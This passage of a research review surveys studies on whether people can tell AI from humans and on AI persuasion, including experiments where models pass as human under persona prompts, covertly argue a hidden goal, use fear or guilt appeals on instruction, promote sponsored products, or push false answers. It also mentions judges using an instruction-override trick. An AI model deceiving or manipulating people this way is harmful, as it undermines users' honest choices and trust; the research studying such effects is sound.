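Live chats also contain information that human judges don't use. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, tested software on 557 of the longer pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiments. The original judges had been right on 54.6% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI text from statistical patterns, was right on 89.4%. The persona prompt reduced human accuracy from 69% to 40% but hardly affected GPTZero's. GPTZero was right on only 59% of the pairs with ELIZA, which doesn't write like a modern language model.

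The persona-prompted machines were convincing but still distinguishable from people. A person may not be able to learn to do what GPTZero does, since it calculates how probable each word is. People can, however, see the features in Zhao's experiment, which were listed from what judges reported noticing. Someone who knew how much weight to give each feature could in principle have done far better than the average judge.

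### Where some readers do much better

Some people do seem to have learned to recognize longer machine-written texts. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had people read 300 non-fiction articles and say whether a human or an AI had written each one. A majority vote of five frequent users got only one article wrong, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or otherwise altered to disguise their origin. The five had no special training and received no feedback.

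A majority vote is more accurate than its members, so the individual readers need not have been nearly perfect. If five readers made independent mistakes and were each right 93% of the time, their majority vote would also get about one article in 300 wrong. Even 93% is far above anything human judges achieved as a group with GPT-5's story answers or the persona chats.

Experience also seems to help with speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, collected 2,968 verdicts from 397 people who listened to recorded conversations. Listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those least familiar. Younger listeners also did better than older ones, while gender and education made little difference. Listeners heard one conversation at a time, so some of the gap may reflect differences in trust as well as skill.

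Experience most likely helps in Li's test and not in Jones and Bergen's chats because it teaches people how AI systems normally write and sound, and a persona prompt removes those signs. The speech systems in Li's test passed as human in only 7% to 31% of trials, so an experienced listener had plenty to notice. Language models acting as judges show the same pattern as people. Hager and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 96% of the time when the machine had no persona and 59% when it had one.

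The amount of text also matters. An article contains hundreds of words, but the typical five-minute chat had eight messages, about half of them from the witness, and the persona prompt included an instruction to keep most replies under five words. The chats may have contained too little text for any human reader to judge, however experienced.

Measurement may explain part of the contrast. The standard deviation due to luck in a reader's score is at most about 3 points over 300 verdicts, but can reach 25 points over four games. A few excellent judges could therefore have taken part in Jones and Bergen's experiments without anybody noticing. Measurement can't be the only explanation, because the students who read 50 transcripts each also showed no effect of experience. Giving readers like Russell's five a long series of persona chats would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have done so.

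### The argument over expert judges

Jones and Bergen used lay judges, in line with the usual reading of Turing, but they propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably recognize these systems. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a proper test needs judges experienced in detecting language models. They also argue that no machine should score above 50%, and that a higher score therefore shows the experiment was done badly.

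Jones and Bergen point out a gap in that last argument. People differ in how human they seem to strangers, so a machine can appear more human than most of its competitors even in a perfectly run experiment.

The better argument for experts is that lay judges share blind spots. If nearly everyone believes that machines can't write colloquial Finnish, a lay panel will report that a machine is indistinguishable from a person when it only writes better than they expected. The kind of expertise matters, though. The Finnish judges were native speakers and experts in the language, but their knowledge misled them because they had the wrong idea about AI. Specialist knowledge can help when it comes from experience the machine lacks. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

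But deployed systems meet ordinary people, and a system may fool them even if experts can detect it. Experts matter more when the claim is that a system is indistinguishable from a human, but even then they may no longer be the strictest judges available. The detector GPTZero has already shown that the persona chats differ from human ones, with no need to find an exceptional person.

Experts would still be useful for finding out what other people could learn. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them, but few judges did either. These tactics may work, or more skilful judges may just happen to use them. Assigning tactics to judges at random could show which explanation is right.

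Even lay judges in these tests have an advantage over the public, because they know that a machine may be present and are trying to detect it. Hager and colleagues note that such questioning may draw out more clues than ordinary conversation. Someone who answers a friendly message from a stranger may never ask whether a machine wrote it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones said that people who meet strangers online "should be much less confident" that they are talking to a human.

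## Persuasion and manipulation experiments

Nearly everyone in a persuasion experiment takes part only once, so researchers can't calculate tail averages, and the main evidence on how people differ comes from subgroup results. Few studies report many subgroup results. Far more evidence exists on how the persuasive effect varies with the model, its instructions, the topic and the setting.

### Models, instructions and settings

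For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults to talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 11.8 points towards the side it argued, compared with 8.6 points for a version from August 2024. The researchers believe that the two versions differ only in their later training. Models moved people 10.6 points on average when told to use facts and evidence, and 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as they could. None of the study's three research questions is about which people are easiest to persuade.

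The setting made a much larger difference in a shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In the experiment, 2,012 US e-book readers chose a book from a large catalog. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first, 22% of people chose one. When a chatbot listed them first but described every book neutrally, 27% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61% did. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels added, the figure was 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

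Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models they used. They leave the question of whether traits such as knowledge of AI matter for future work. Their sample was also fairly uniform, since the screening survey excluded about 65% of respondents for not reading e-books often enough. Each participant chose only one book, so the 61% doesn't show how much individuals differ.

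*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI persuaders with human ones. On average there was almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations in favor of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09). About 76% of the variation in results was more than chance would produce, but this is variation between studies, so it doesn't show how much people differ. The AI model, the topic area and whether people had a conversation or read a single message together seemed to account for 82% of the variation between studies. However, with only 12 results to explain, a statistical model with that many terms will fit well partly by luck.

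### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to compare topics and populations more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, one experiment for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The persuader was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

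Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments they said how far they supported a proposal. In finance they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to each of three conditions:

- The comparison group turned over flip cards with short arguments.
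- A second group chatted for at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions not to deceive.
- A third group chatted with a model that also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

The cards were one-sided as well, so the results measure the model's advantage over one-sided cards, not over no persuasion at all.

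Afterwards participants gave their opinion again. If they had started neutral or on the side that the model or cards argued for, they counted as "strengthened" when they moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. If they had started on the other side, they counted as "flipped" when they crossed the midpoint. The researchers also asked everyone to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or talking to an adviser, and to commit money from their bonus payment.

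The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts for the three countries combined. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. An odds ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards.

| Outcome | Domain | Flip cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate | Odds ratios against flip cards |
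|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Policy | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 and 1.46 |
| | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 and 4.76 |
| | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 and 1.04 |
| Belief flipped | Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 and 2.10 |
| | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 and 3.44 |
| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 and 1.42 |
| Commitment in principle | Policy | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25 and 1.34 |
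| | Finance | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 and 1.20 |
| | Health | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 and 1.07 |
| Commitment of money | Policy | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 and 1.25 |
| | Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 and 1.52 |
| | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 and 1.16 |

The model's advantage was largest in finance and smallest in health, where the model without manipulation instructions strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Part of this gap comes from the cards, because the health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually effective. They strengthened the beliefs of 58% of people, against 17% for the finance cards. The manipulative model strengthened more beliefs in health (59%) than in finance (49%), although its odds ratio was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance. A reader who saw only the odds ratios might conclude that people are hard to influence about health, even though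 more than half of them moved a long way.

Instructing the model to manipulate people changed its behavior more than its results. In the policy experiments, 30% of the manipulative model's messages contained at least one of the eight techniques the researchers looked for, compared with 9% for the other model. Yet the two models' results differed significantly in only three of the 12 comparisons. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, but this does not show that such appeals backfire, because the model may have used them more often on people who were already resisting. Fresh and Shin identified this problem with studying what happens within a conversation.

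### What the country differences mean

For every outcome in every domain, at least two of the three countries differed significantly. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise tests, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that results from one region may not hold in another, but the tests do not cleanly measure how susceptible each population is.

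One reason is that the tests pool all three conditions, including the flip cards, when comparing how often each outcome occurred. Suppose 10% of people in one country donate after seeing the cards and 15% after talking with the model, while in another country the figures are 30% and 35%. The model adds 5 percentage points in both countries, but the overall donation rates are very different. To compare susceptibility, the researchers would have to calculate the model's advantage over the cards in each country and compare the results.

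The materials also differed between countries. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers. Americans discussed public broadcasting, work requirements for the health program Medicaid, and police use of live facial recognition. British participants discussed taxes on private schools, high-speed rail and facial recognition. The investment funds and bonus payments in India differed from those in the other two countries. Adapting the materials made the experiments more realistic in each country, but a difference in results between India and the UK might reflect the topics, the money at stake or the people recruited.

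A ranking of countries by susceptibility would also depend on whether the researchers worried more about beliefs or about actions. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to make both kinds of commitment.

Even a proper comparison of the model's advantage would be imprecise. Only about half of the participants qualify for each belief measure, which leaves roughly 150 Indian participants per condition in each domain. The margin of error for the difference between India's effect and the UK's would be about 13 points, larger than the model's 9-point advantage in strengthening policy beliefs. The researchers also asked participants about their knowledge of AI, attitudes to financial risk and concern for their health. These answers could define subgroups too, but participants gave them after the persuasion, which may have influenced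 their answers.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In most of these experiments, people talk with a persuader because researchers pay them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that comes up during ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot with features such as web search and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

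After 3,160 people had used the chatbot for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to different versions. For 1,422 people, the chatbot began to argue quietly against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in a conversation. The other 1,738 kept the unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. The researchers assigned 632 people from this second group to a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey, and 514 of those 632 answered the survey.

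Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069 standard deviations). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about payments of $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion shifted answers by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted them by an estimated 21 points.

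This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances to bring it up. Among people who received the intended argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in open conversations.

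An average effect of 0.034 standard deviations is small, but it could arise if a tenth of people moved by 0.34, about as much as after an open conversation, and nobody else moved. Velez and colleagues looked for such people in 17 subgroups chosen before they collected the outcome data. The effect was larger among people who used the chatbot most during the first four weeks, and among people who had reported moderate use of AI before the study. Most differences between subgroups could be due to chance, and these two results do not suggest any obvious type of vulnerable person.

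People who trusted the chatbot moved by 0.060 standard deviations and people who didn't by 0.021, a difference that was far from significant (p = 0.38). The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.044 for the difference, so the data are compatible with trusting people moving anywhere from 0.05 standard deviations less than the others to 0.13 more. The experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.087, which is two and a half times the average effect. It therefore gives good evidence that stealth persuasion has a small effect on average, but very little evidence about whether trusting people are at greater risk.

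Heavy users might be persuaded more because they are more open to the chatbot or because they see more of its arguments. To test the effect of exposure, the researchers replayed people's earlier conversations and predicted how often the chatbot would have had an opening to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest received 0.78. The first group was no more persuaded than the second. This makes exposure a less likely explanation, though the groups differed by only about one short mention, which may have been too little to matter.

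The researchers invited nearly five million voters, but only 4,423 enrolled, and those who did knew that they might encounter persuasive material. People who are unusually easy to influence may be rarer or more common among such volunteers than among the public.

### Do different groups move by similar amounts?

The lack of clear subgroup differences is consistent with the work of political scientist Alexander Coppock. *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) argues that persuasive information moves people in the same direction and by about the same amount, whatever their politics or background. After reading arguments for a policy, its supporters and opponents both become slightly more favorable, so the gap between them stays about the same. Coppock's view contradicts the idea that people reject arguments they dislike or even move the other way. In 2020, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck reported a similar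 pattern for campaign advertising. Across 59 experiments, the effects were small regardless of the message or the audience.

If Coppock is right, the rates for groups defined by age or party will be close to the mean, and reporting only the mean loses little information about those groups. But the thesis is about group averages. If all the change in opinion came from a tenth of Democrats and a tenth of Republicans, the lines would still be parallel, just as the two cities in panel B had the same fooling rate.

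In the open conversations about basic income, supporters of the policy moved by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. This may not be a counterexample, because supporters heard arguments against the policy and opponents heard arguments for it, and the arguments against may have been better. A fair test gives both groups the same message. With the stealth chatbot, opponents moved more (0.057 versus 0.022), probably because arguments in favor were easier for the chatbot to bring up.

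The petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, fit the thesis less easily. In two studies with 14,779 UK adults, a language model tried to persuade people to sign a real petition, for example for electoral reform or against facial recognition. The people it tried to persuade were more likely to sign than people who discussed an unrelated topic, by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. In the second study, the choice among eight strategies made only a moderate difference, with effects ranging from 16.2 to 23.7 points.

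The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but they increased signing mainly among people who did. The researchers describe this as the difference between persuading and mobilizing. The analysis was exploratory, although they checked that the pattern did not arise because supporters had little room to move up the attitude scale. In a safety test, the same group can therefore be among the least affected when researchers measure opinions and among the most affected when they measure actions.

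Coppock's thesis could still hold despite the result for signing if people sign once their motivation passes some threshold. Suppose motivation follows a normal curve in each group and the conversation raises everyone's motivation by half a standard deviation. If 40% of supporters and 5% of the others would have signed anyway, those shares rise to 60% and 13%, so the same shift in motivation adds 20 points in one group and 8 in the other. A threshold doesn't explain why attitudes moved more among non-supporters. It also fits poorly with another of the researchers' findings, that the models and strategies with the largest effects on attitudes were not the ones with the largest effects on signing.

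### Ceiling effects and the choice of scale

The threshold example shows that "the same amount" depends on what researchers measure. Percentage points and odds ratios can rank the same groups differently. Suppose a machine argues for a false claim in three groups, where 10%, 50% and 85% of people would endorse the claim anyway. The middle columns of the table show what happens if the machine raises endorsement by 10 percentage points in every group. The last column shows the increase if the odds ratio is 2.25 in every group instead.

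| Endorse the claim anyway | After a 10-point rise | Odds ratio for that rise | Persuasion rate for that rise | Rise if the odds ratio is 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2.25 | 11% | 10 points |
| 50% | 60% | 1.5 | 20% | 19 points |
| 85% | 95% | 3.4 | 67% | 8 points |

The three groups in the middle columns are equally susceptible when measured in percentage points. The group where 50% already agree is the least susceptible by odds ratio, and the group where 10% already agree is the least susceptible by persuasion rate, which leaves out people who already agree. All three descriptions are correct, but percentage points are usually the most useful for estimating harm, because multiplying them by the size of a group gives the net number of extra people who adopt the claim. An odds ratio cannot be converted into that number without the rate in the comparison group.

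In the DeepMind finance experiments, the manipulative model's effects on strengthening and flipping beliefs were nearly the same in percentage points, at 32 and 30. The corresponding odds ratios were 4.76 and 3.44, which suggest that the model was clearly better at reinforcing opinions than at reversing them.

The limits of a rating scale can also create false differences in how persuadable groups seem, or hide real ones. Suppose that a message would move everyone 10 points up a scale from 0 to 100. Opponents who start at 40 move the full 10 points. If half of the supporters start at 80 and half at 96, they move 10 and 4 points, an average of 7, and seem less persuadable than the opponents. If supporters would instead move 20 points but all start at 90, they move only 10, the same as the opponents. The stealth experiment mostly avoided this problem by presenting each person with arguments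 against their existing view, which left nearly everybody room to move. Its effect did not vary with how strongly people held that view.

Scoring rules can create apparent differences in how easily people are persuaded. Under DeepMind's rules, someone who rates a policy at 45 needs to rise by just over 5 points to count as flipped in favor of it, while someone at 55 needs to rise by 22.5 points to count as strengthened. In the policy experiments, the manipulative model raised the rate of flips by 18 percentage points and the rate of strengthening by 9. The larger effect on flips may only reflect the smaller change required, so it doesn't show that opponents were twice as persuadable as supporters.

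### Personalized messages

If people differ greatly in which arguments move them, a persuader who knows something about each person should do much better than one who doesn't. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in several ways, including giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, or training it on data that included age, ideology and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o was several times larger.

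Other evidence is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues contrast this result with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages that an AI tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. The effect of targeting may depend on the topic. Velez and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which ordinary and targeted messages both shifted views on basic income, but only targeted messages clearly shifted views on an immigration policy. In the shopping experiment, people were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot linked it to their tastes more than it did the other books. But the chatbot chose when to do this, and it may have had more opportunity with people who were already interested in the book.

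A profile provides only part of the benefit of tailoring. A chatbot without one can still respond to what a person writes, so the "unpersonalized" conversations in these experiments probably contained some tailoring.

The small gain from personalization fits Coppock's thesis, but it does not show that everyone is equally persuadable. Suppose half the population moves 18 points after hearing any argument and the other half moves 2. The average is 10, and matching arguments to people adds nothing, but a persuader who talks only to the first half moves them 18 points. Now suppose there are two arguments, and each person moves 18 points after hearing one and 2 after hearing the other. Choosing an argument at random again gives an average of 10, but matching raises it to 18 for everybody. The 2025 experiments are good evidence against large differences in which arguments work on whom, at least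 for political issues and the personal data the researchers used. They did not test whether some people are easier to persuade whatever the argument.

To exploit that kind of difference, someone would have to identify persuadable people in advance. If Coppock is right, party and age may not help much. A questionnaire designed for the purpose might work better. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, such a questionnaire predicted who would give in, but only modestly.

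## Questionnaires and tests of susceptibility

Researchers could measure the risk to vulnerable people much more cheaply if they could identify those people before a test began. Psychologists have developed several instruments that might help. Some are questionnaires about a person's habits and attitudes, and others are tests that use material researchers know to be true or false.

### Asking people about themselves

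Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, developed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II), mainly to study why people go along with fraud. They started with 138 statements from existing questionnaires and removed those that fitted poorly, which left 54 in ten subscales. The subscales cover traits such as self-control, sensation seeking, openness to social influence, attitude to advertising and *need for cognition*, a tendency toward effortful thinking. Low self-control and low need for cognition count as signs of susceptibility.

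The scale's reliability was about 0.95 among Mechanical Turk workers and 0.82 among 6,609 people who found the survey through the BBC Future website. These figures are Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how well scores on the scale would correlate with scores on another 54 statements of the same kind. But a scale this long can be reliable even if its statements have little in common. The Spearman–Brown formula gives an average correlation between two statements of about 0.24 for the Mechanical Turk workers and only 0.08 for the BBC sample. The workers' figure may be higher partly because agreeing with a statement usually counts as a sign of susceptibility, so people who tend to agree with everything score high across the scale.

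The BBC volunteers also rated how believable they had found ten kinds of scam when they first came across them. These ratings had a correlation of 0.25 with their StP-II scores, which is about 6% of the variance. The ten subscales together explained roughly 10% of the variation in whether people had found at least one scam believable. Modic and colleagues report 31% for whether people had lost anything to a scam, but that model also included whether they had responded to one. People usually have to respond to a scam to lose money to it, and responding raised the odds of a loss almost twelvefold.

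All of this relies on memory and self-description. People who have lost money to a fraudster may rate their own self-control lower because of it, and the correlation would then make the scale look better at predicting future losses than it is. Tang, Lam and Garrett tested a 30-item version on 1,287 Canadians and confirmed that it has the intended ten subscales, but this doesn't show that it predicts losses well.

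*I should have known better* (Teunisse, Case and colleagues, 2020) presents the Gullibility Scale, which has 12 statements, some about persuadability and the others about insensitivity to signs that somebody is untrustworthy. The researchers checked it on scam victims and members of the Skeptics Society. These groups are so different that a scale could separate them and still be of little use with ordinary people.

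George, Teunisse and Case (2020) ran a better test in *Gotcha! Behavioural validation of the Gullibility Scale*. They gave the scale to 219 psychology students and sent them simulated phishing emails six weeks later. The students who clicked on a link had significantly higher scores. Because the questionnaire came first and the outcome was an action, being fooled by the emails could not have influenced the answers. But a significant difference between averages doesn't show how well the scale would identify individual clickers.

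### Testing people with headlines

The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST) measures what people can do instead of what they say about themselves. In the full version, people sort 20 headlines, half real and half fake, into the two categories. Its developers took real headlines from outlets such as Reuters and generated fake ones with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used expert reviews and the answers of 409 Americans to reduce 413 candidate headlines to 20. The total score has a reliability of about 0.79. Scores from two sittings eight to nine months apart had a correlation of 0.58, so the test measures something fairly lasting.

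Two people with the same total score can have different fooling rates. Suppose each sorts 15 of 20 headlines correctly. The first recognizes all ten real headlines but only five of the fakes, a fooling rate of 50%, while the second recognizes all ten fakes but only five of the real ones, a fooling rate of zero. The developers therefore recommend reporting results for real and fake headlines separately, along with any general leaning towards distrust or naivety.

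A questionnaire designed with such tests in mind can predict their results fairly well. *Development and validation of the Misinformation Susceptibility Self-Report (MiSS)* describes a 15-item questionnaire whose correlations with the MIST and two other tests of political and health claims range from 0.52 to 0.64. These correlations are more than twice as large as the one between StP-II and the believability of scams.

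### Advice from an AI system that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* provides the most direct evidence on whether StP-II can predict whom an AI system will mislead. In all four of its experiments, people answered up to 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car accelerating forward. The participants then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

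Jones and colleagues told the adviser which answer to argue for, whether or not it was true. Depending on the group, the adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four discussions. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth discussion. "Feedback" means that participants saw the correct answer after each discussion.

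| Experiment and adviser | Adviser always right before | Right half of the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: One-line hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
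| 4: Another participant, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

The experiments used different kinds of questions for the last discussion, so their rates are not comparable. The first two used a question that the participant was unsure of. The third used the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so every success there was a case of fooling. The fourth used questions that participants were confident about, whether or not their answers were correct.

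People who received feedback learned to rely less on an adviser that was always wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. In the third experiment, a one-line hint succeeded only 17% of the time overall, compared with 42% for a conversation, so participants were not simply accepting anything that came from an AI system.

Participants were only slightly better at resisting false claims than true ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the truth of an AI adviser's claim was unrelated to the adviser's record. The advisers succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. If adopting a true claim counts as a hit and adopting a false one as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.3. As a group, these people were closer to Ruth, who couldn't tell the two kinds of case apart, than to Tom. Part of the small difference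 may have come from the advisers, because GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up when defending a falsehood.

### What StP-II adds

Participants in the first three experiments filled in StP-II after their last conversation. In the pooled data, success was 3.9 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation in score. The relationship was of similar size in all three experiments, but it was distinguishable from zero only in the third, which had 420 participants. The weak results in the first two (123 and 128 participants) are therefore probably due to small samples rather than a real difference between the experiments.

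The relationship came mainly from the need for cognition subscale. A decrease of one standard deviation in that subscale alone also went with a 3.9-point increase in the adviser's success. People who dislike effortful thinking may be less willing to work through an adviser's dense arguments. However, after correction for testing ten subscales, the subscale's relationship with the adviser's success was not quite significant (p = 0.054), though its relationship with changes in confidence was.

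People who rated themselves more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at the start, but they were not detectably harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence about experts.

Suppose that StP-II scores follow a normal curve and that an adviser's success rate rises linearly with them, by 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation. The most vulnerable tenth of people, as measured by score, would average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so an adviser would succeed with them about 7 points more often than with people in general (1.75 × 3.9 = 6.8). An average success rate of 60% would become 67% in the top tenth and 53% in the bottom tenth.

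The most persuadable tenth of people could be more than 7 points above average. If people's true rates also followed a normal curve, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the most persuadable tenth would average 35 points above the mean. Selecting people by StP-II score would capture only a fifth of that difference, because most of those selected would not be in the most persuadable tenth. The experiments can't show how large the true spread is, because each participant disagreed with the adviser in only three discussions.

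A person's confidence in their original answer predicted an AI adviser's success much better than their StP-II score did. Among people who started with the right answer, the adviser's predicted success fell from 82% for those who were 50% confident to 60% for those who were 90% confident. In an earlier trial of the questions with 90 students, the standard deviation of confidence was about 26 points. At the same rate of decline, a difference that large would change the adviser's success by about 14 points, more than three times the effect of one standard deviation in StP-II score. Among people who started with the wrong answer, predicted success fell less, from 83% to 77%.

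But confidence in one answer does not show how easily someone is fooled in general. A participant who is hard to talk out of a belief about balloons may be easy to persuade about coin flips. People were also wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

People's opinions of an adviser also did not fully predict their behavior. Participants in the first experiment rated the reliability of the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them adopted its last answer. A questionnaire about how trusting people are could likewise fail to predict how they behave.

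### Who misjudges headlines

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined the raw data from 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged whether news headlines were true or false. People were right 68% of the time and judged 33% of the false headlines to be true. The researchers fitted one signal detection model to all the verdicts to separate how each trait related to sensitivity from how it related to response bias.

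The table shows the estimates with 95% credible intervals. For comparison, average sensitivity was 1.19. The cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, measured analytical thinking.

| Characteristic | Sensitivity | Leaning towards "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Older | +0.38 (0.29 to 0.47) | −0.19 (−0.24 to −0.14) |
| More educated | +0.07 (0.00 to 0.13) | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) |
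| Better at analytical thinking | +0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) | −0.19 (−0.26 to −0.12) |
| Republican, compared with Democrat | −0.42 (−0.51 to −0.32) | +0.12 (0.06 to 0.17) |
| Headline fits the reader's politics | +0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20) | +0.29 (0.22 to 0.37) |

Older people and analytical thinkers believed fewer false headlines, both because they were better at telling true from false and because they were more inclined to answer "false".

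According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Educated but easily fooled?*, educated people are just as likely to fall for misinformation as less educated people. That fairly describes their sensitivity. But more education also came with a slight tendency to answer "true", so educated people were, if anything, a little more likely to believe both false and true headlines.

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) searched more widely for predictors and had more success with sensitivity than with bias. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, they measured 15 traits and tested people on political claims in one study and claims about COVID-19 vaccines in another. In both studies, people with higher sensitivity tended to do better at cognitive reflection and to be more open to evidence against their own views. They also tended to be less inclined to believe conspiracy theories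 or to find nonsense profound.

People also differed in how readily they accepted claims in general, and in how strongly they favored claims on their own side (*myside bias*). Both differences explained a good deal of the variation in who believed misinformation, but none of the 15 traits reliably predicted either. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* likewise found only small associations between traits and response bias. So a questionnaire may help find people who can't tell true claims from false ones, but it is less likely to find people who can tell them apart fairly well and are too trusting.

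### Is being easily fooled one trait?

If the same people were easy to fool in every way, researchers could choose one vulnerable group and use it in every test. The evidence for a single trait is strongest among tests that use one kind of material. The MIST correlates at 0.58 with a separate test of COVID-19 headlines, and at 0.50 and 0.54 with tests of misleading social media posts. Measurement error lowers such figures, so if two tests each have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.73 will appear as 0.58. The format also seems to matter little, as *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes* (2022) found.

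Even among tests of misinformation, the correlation between the MIST and another set of items was only 0.26. A person's credulity can also vary from one headline to the next. In the meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues, people were clearly more inclined to call a headline true if it fitted their politics. Changing the headlines could therefore change whether a Republican or a Democrat was the most easily fooled judge.

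The links grow weaker as the kinds of deception become less alike. The correlation between StP-II and the believability of scams is 0.25. The strongest StP-II predictor of being deceived was openness to social influence in the scam survey, where each point on that scale raised the odds of believing a scam by 37%, but low need for cognition in the experiments with AI advisers. A lack of premeditation did not predict belief in scams once the other subscales were in the model.

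Need for cognition doesn't reliably protect people from being fooled either. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* cites evidence that the trait has limited or inconsistent links with susceptibility to misinformation once researchers control for general cognitive ability. The review *Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs* reports mixed results for belief in the paranormal and in conspiracies.

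People with higher MIST scores tended to trust scientists more (a correlation of 0.36) but the government slightly less (−0.11). A trusting person may therefore be harder or easier to fool, depending on whom they trust.

Lie detection is the clearest exception to any general trait of ability, since people judging lies differ much more in trust than in skill. Ability probably matters more for headlines, because readers can compare them with what they already know. They know much less that would help them judge a videotaped stranger's account of an ordinary day. This kind of ability should help against an AI system that lies about history or medicine, but not much against one that invents a personal story.

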